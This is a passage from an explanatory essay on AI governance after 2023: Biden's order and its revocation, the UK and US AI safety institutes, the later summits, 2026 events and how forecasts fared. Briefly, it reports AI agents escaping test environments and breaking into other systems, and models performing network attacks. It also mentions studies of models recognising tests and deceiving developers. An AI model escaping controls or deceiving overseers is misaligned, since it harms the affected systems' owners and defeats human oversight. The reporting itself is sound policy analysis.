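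Critics noticed other gaps. One account of the summit, which a LessWrong reader shared under Barnett's essay, described almost no discussion of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It suggested that regulators could not picture capable agents while the existing ones were mediocre, just as they had not seen what GPT-3 implied until ChatGPT appeared. Another commenter feared that governments would pass mostly sensible rules but leave a "massive gaping hole" for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The order did ask for a study of such models, but in the meantime, as Mowshowitz observed, a developer could meet the duty to report how it protected its weights by writing that it had posted them on a file-sharing network.

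### Whose interests would the rules serve?

Another LessWrong commenter expected little from regulation because profitable industries so often capture their regulators. The commenter argued that oil and drug companies do much as they like, and that tobacco and asbestos makers held off serious rules for decades, until the harm was bad enough that the public demanded change. Those dangers were also much easier to understand than AI. The tobacco example counts against Barnett's expectation that rules would tighten as evidence came in, because regulators took years to act on the evidence. Still, the examples are hand-picked, and civil aviation is a more hopeful one. One purpose of the British institute was to give governments test results free of commercial pressure, although it relied on the companies' goodwill for access to their models.

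Others accused the companies of wanting regulation because it would burden their rivals. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought warnings of extinction would lead to regulatory capture and leave a few firms from China and the American West Coast in control. The executive order gives this theory little support, since it required no licences and no open-source project came near its reporting threshold. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers who favour open models, judged the order good news for openness on balance. Someone at the image-generation company Midjourney remarked that one report is a negligible burden for a firm that spends $50 million on a single training run.

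Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was more worried about what the order would become. "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch," he wrote, arguing that a fixed threshold would catch smaller and smaller companies and that governments tend to increase reporting requirements over time. That November, in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he urged governments not to stifle open-source development and to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Jim Fan of Nvidia agreed, giving the example of a gun mounted on a robot dog and guided by image-recognition software of under 100 million parameters, which no compute threshold would catch.

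Mowshowitz replied that regulating applications alone would need far more surveillance, because officials would have to check what everyone asked of every general-purpose model. Very few organisations can afford to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. He added that better algorithms would make the same amount of computation more dangerous each year, so the threshold might have to fall. Fan's robot is a good argument for regulating uses too, but it doesn't show that governments can ignore the largest models.

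Opponents also attacked the order's legal basis. At a U.S. House hearing, a member from South Carolina cited a letter in which the attorneys general of 20 states objected to the use of the Defense Production Act, on much the same grounds as the Mercatus Center. Ng's objection was broader, and he still held it after the order had ended. His 2026 letter *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* compared AI rules with the hundreds of hours of training that many American states require of professional hair braiders. By then he accepted that AI's ability to find software flaws was a legitimate risk, but he still dismissed extinction as science fiction.

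These opponents thought something had changed. They agreed with Mowshowitz that the order did little by itself, but they also agreed with Barnett that governments would probably go further, and they feared that. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought the fiercest opponents were acting wisely given their own views, because they fought a threat as soon as they saw the first sign of it.

### The harms already here

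Many campaigners thought governments were focusing on the wrong dangers. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter organised by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign Connected by Data. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO, called the summit a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation" about existential risk. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quoted their examples of harm that people already suffered, such as being fired by an algorithm or treated unfairly on a loan because of their postcode. The signatories also objected that the companies building the most advanced systems had helped to shape the rules while workers were excluded.

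Big Brother Watch's *We've had dangerous AI with us for decades* (2023) also accused Sunak's government of hypocrisy. While Sunak spoke of protecting people from future AI, his government was pushing a bill through Parliament that would weaken data protection law, one of people's best defences against automated decisions. This is another version of the prediction that governments would sleepwalk, in which they overlook present harms because they are focused on more dramatic ones.

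The summit's British organisers had written beforehand that they did not mean to minimise bias or job losses, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the new institute's remit also ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. Neither point addresses the complaint about who attended the summit.

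*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a late-2023 analysis whose author worked in AI governance, used several rough measures to test whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, which supports the critics. Biden's order, however, dealt at length with discrimination, privacy and fraud. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. A statistical model of Google searches mostly showed no clear effect in either direction. The author admitted that the model left out likely confounders, and a few months is a short time for funders to change course.

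Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a better test. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read five news headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which most people considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There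 was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of worry about AI. They are weaker evidence about ministers, who have limited meetings and staff and must choose what a summit will discuss. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) suggested avoiding part of this choice by building institutions that reduce existing risks and can deal with new ones as people learn more about them.

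### Too successful, too soon

In June 2023 a contributor to the EA Forum who shared the fear of extinction worried that the campaign had succeeded too early. The contributor thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. If so, the public would hear urgent warnings from famous scientists and then see no such disaster for years. By 2028 the warnings might look silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on the exhaustion of natural resources, later did to many people. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would be embarrassed just as the real danger approached and advocates most needed governments to listen.

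The author wanted people to keep giving warnings, but suggested saying openly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive. The author also thought advocates should work with the researchers who study bias and other present harms, because in five years those researchers might look like the ones who had been right. Advocates also should not assume that everyone now agreed with them. The security expert Bruce Schneier, for example, signed the CAIS statement, but two days after its publication he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he expected to see any new security risks long before truly dangerous machines arrived. He added that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

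One commenter replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if dangerous AI was decades away, so few people would accuse the advocates of crying wolf. The author called this a strong counter-argument and "plausible-to-likely". Another commenter disagreed, saying that if AI became more impressive every year and brought large benefits without a catastrophe, people might grow more confident that the warnings had been wrong.

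## What became of the 2023 measures, and whose forecasts held up?

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other Biden-era orders and memoranda. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cites diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but gives no reason specific to AI. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation.

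The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order. The Commerce Department had begun requiring reports from AI companies in early 2024, and that September it proposed a regulation to make them routine. It had not finished the regulation when Biden left office, and no federal rule has replaced the duty since. The revocation did not automatically close the American AI safety institute, because Trump told his advisers to review what agencies had done under the order and to rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit.

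### The two institutes

Both institutes survived but dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By mid-2026 it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in its first year. Leading companies by then let it test models before release. The institute still studies alignment and whether models could copy themselves or evade human control, although its new name suggests a narrower interest in hackers and terrorists.

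The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported the institute's finding that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. The institute was also studying whether models recognise when someone is testing them, which bears directly on deceptive alignment. According to Eastern Eye, the institute suspended further testing of Anthropic's Mythos model after an incident in which it had allowed unrestricted internet access without close enough supervision.

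The institute still cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, questioned whether it was still fit for purpose as demands for regulation grew. The government responded that month by pledging an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a new biosecurity laboratory (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

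The American institute has fared worse. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that would change the institute's name but leave its duties largely unchanged. A few days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, chose a name without "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

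Its current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary testing agreements with companies and "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Staff must also look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the systems of foreign adversaries. The remit does not mention the risk of an American model deceiving its own developers. CAISSI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, a task far removed from what the governments at Bletchley had in mind for AI safety institutes.

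ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) put it at about $15 million by including part of a loan, and reported that the British institute had more than three times the staff. The White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days in the job. The next resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

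Even so, CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington. Its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who in 2013 had disputed Yudkowsky's pessimism about elites. Hiring people like him is the kind of good-faith effort Christiano had expected. But Transformer noted that neither officials nor companies were legally required to listen to the centre. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their new models, they credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities but did not credit the American centre with finding any.

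In June 2026, the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and Congress began asking why in August. However, the centre's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, listed by NIST, is open for public comment until February 2027.

### The summits after Bletchley

Governments did hold the two further summits they had planned at Bletchley. At the first, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep within those limits. This promise was more definite than anything companies had agreed to at Bletchley, but nobody could enforce it.

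The Paris summit of February 2025 was a retreat from the earlier focus on safety. The French hosts put more emphasis on investment and the public benefits of AI, and the American institute took no part. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text offered too little on global governance and national security. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that its ministers had lost interest in dangerous AI. Still, the series had drifted from safety, and its name changed from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit in Paris and then the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

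### Why governments became active again

Events in the spring of 2026 made it harder to dismiss the alarm of 2023 as short-lived, as a pessimist could reasonably have done at the end of 2025. That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made large cyberattacks much easier to automate. According to IFP, an American think tank, the federal government was "largely unprepared" despite more than a year of warnings. Within days the White House set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks.

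Trump signed his own order on advanced AI on 2 June. The White House had postponed the signing of an almost identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the ceremony (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Biden's order required companies to report on a wide range of dangers but gave officials no right to examine the models. Trump's order concerns cyberattacks and invites companies to give officials the models themselves, for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Companies can decline, and the order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a licence requirement.

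Outsiders also cannot tell how well it works. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are dangerous enough to qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the same director would set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had completed the voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September.

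The government took its strongest action outside this framework. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Nothing in Biden's order had gone nearly as far. But Transformer described the decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, in which CAISI's tests apparently counted for little. Other officials then pressed the department to help reopen access. The episode is strong evidence that an American government would sometimes hold back a leading model, but much weaker evidence that officials can do so for good reasons or keep it up.

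Congress has moved more slowly. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the administration in June to support the government's capacity to evaluate advanced AI, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law. The bill would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three more ambitious proposals. All would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but none was law by 4 December.

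The European Commission already has such powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems.

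Axios reported in September that the United States and China had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for dealing with incidents. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The same day, his office published a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, which the institute released as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

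How much of this goes back to 2023 varies by country. A good deal does in Britain, where the government responded to the incidents of 2026 by giving more money to a body Sunak had founded. Australia opened a similar centre in 2026, a year after a leader of the British institute visited its government. The EU was already preparing its AI Act before the Bletchley summit, although the rules for general-purpose models took shape after ChatGPT appeared. The link is weakest in Washington, where Biden's order was no longer in force. When Mythos arrived, the White House relied more on intelligence officials and cabinet members than on the centre set up for this purpose. Newer models and frightening incidents best explain why governments acted in 2026, while the work of 2023 helps explain why Britain had experienced testers ready and America had too few.

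### Scoring the forecasts of November 2023

A commenter on Barnett's essay worried that he was "counting our chickens before they hatch" and named three things that could go wrong. Biden's order might bring fewer resources than people hoped. A Republican president might reverse much of it. Sunak might lose office, which the commenter thought likely, and his successor might care much less about AI risk.

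All three parts of the warning came at least partly true. The American centre's $10 million is small; IFP has costed a fuller programme of monitoring, testing and standards at up to $84 million. Trump revoked the order. Sunak lost the July 2024 election to Keir Starmer, whose government promised binding rules for the most powerful models but did not pass any. The last part of the warning is the hardest to judge, because the institute kept its funding under Starmer, and Burnham talks about losing control of AI at least as seriously as Sunak did. Still, Barnett had based much of his optimism on the actions of two leaders who faced elections within about a year, and the commenter was right to discount those actions for that reason.

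The same commenter also made numerical forecasts, which applied only if AI had not transformed the world by the forecast date. The first was a 75% chance that in January 2028 fewer than 10% of Americans would call AI the most important problem. The commenter put the 2023 figure at under 1%. The forecast looks good so far. In the 2026 poll that Jain described, 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues, so at most 6% could have put it first. A worse incident could change that within thirteen months. Barnett was not much interested in this forecast, because rules can become strict without the public ranking AI above the cost of living.

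The second forecast was about what Evan Hubinger, a researcher known for his work on deceptive alignment, would believe in January 2030. The commenter gave a 60% chance that he would think the risk from deceptive alignment would have been at least 50% higher if people worried about existential risk had never worked on it. The forecast has a clear date and judge, but its outcome would show only what one well-informed person thinks would have happened without that work.

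In a third forecast, the commenter gave a 35% chance that, if a Republican won in 2024, American AI rules in January 2028 would be less strict than when the previous president left office. The commenter then crossed it out as badly defined, which was wise, because two honest judges could easily score it in opposite ways. Trump abolished a reporting duty, which makes the rules less strict, but his administration also blocked models that Biden's order would have let companies release.

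Another LessWrong commenter gave about a 40% chance that by late 2025 respected AI safety people from different camps would clearly call the order largely unhelpful or disappointing. There was no obvious joint verdict of that kind, so the answer is probably "no", the outcome the commenter thought slightly more likely. It is hard to be sure because nobody defined the camps or how many people would count, and because Trump's revocation of the order left safety advocates with less reason to argue about its merits. One of the commenter's fears was that safety researchers would end up in impressive government jobs with little influence. That describes CAISI in 2026 rather well, although the commenter expected the order itself to be the cause, and much of the blame belongs to the next administration.

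Barnett's own forecast is still open and, with eight years left, has the longest to run. He gave 60–90% that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, and 75–94% if transformative AI arrived before then. No federal rule requires such tests. The closest equivalent is a 2025 California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires developers to report certain cases of a model deceiving them to escape their controls but does not require them to test for such deception.

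The commenter who listed the three threats also bet that such rules would come, but thought that detecting and fixing deceptive alignment would probably still be mostly unsolved in 2035.

Barnett also predicted, less precisely, that policy would become much stricter as AI became a larger part of life. But for most of 2025, Washington's rules got weaker while models got better. The blocked models and the bills in Congress suggest that he may have been right about the longer trend, but he had not warned of a reversal, which several of his readers had told him to expect.

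### What they think now

Barnett has since co-founded the AI company Mechanize and become more combative about the danger itself. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. They complained that the book's theory makes no predictions anyone can test on today's models. They also pointed out that language models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because developers released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

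The essay does not revisit his forecasts about government, but it relies on the same premise, that AI will gain power gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that past some point a mistake will be fatal, so the solution has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues answered that a long range separates a helpless program from one that could take over the world, and placed Microsoft somewhere in the middle. A reader replied that some failures might not appear until models are very capable, in which case years of practice on weaker ones would make people wrongly confident. If so, governments could follow Barnett's advice and still act too late.

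David Krueger has moved the other way. Krueger, a computer scientist and former Cambridge professor, spent six months helping to set up the British institute before leaving in early 2024. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. He has called many of the methods in use "silly" and "BS", and thinks they are inadequate to the scale of the problem. Through his new organisation, Evitable, he campaigns for enforceable international limits on what AI can do. He has suggested that stopping the production of advanced AI chips would be the most reliable way to end the race.
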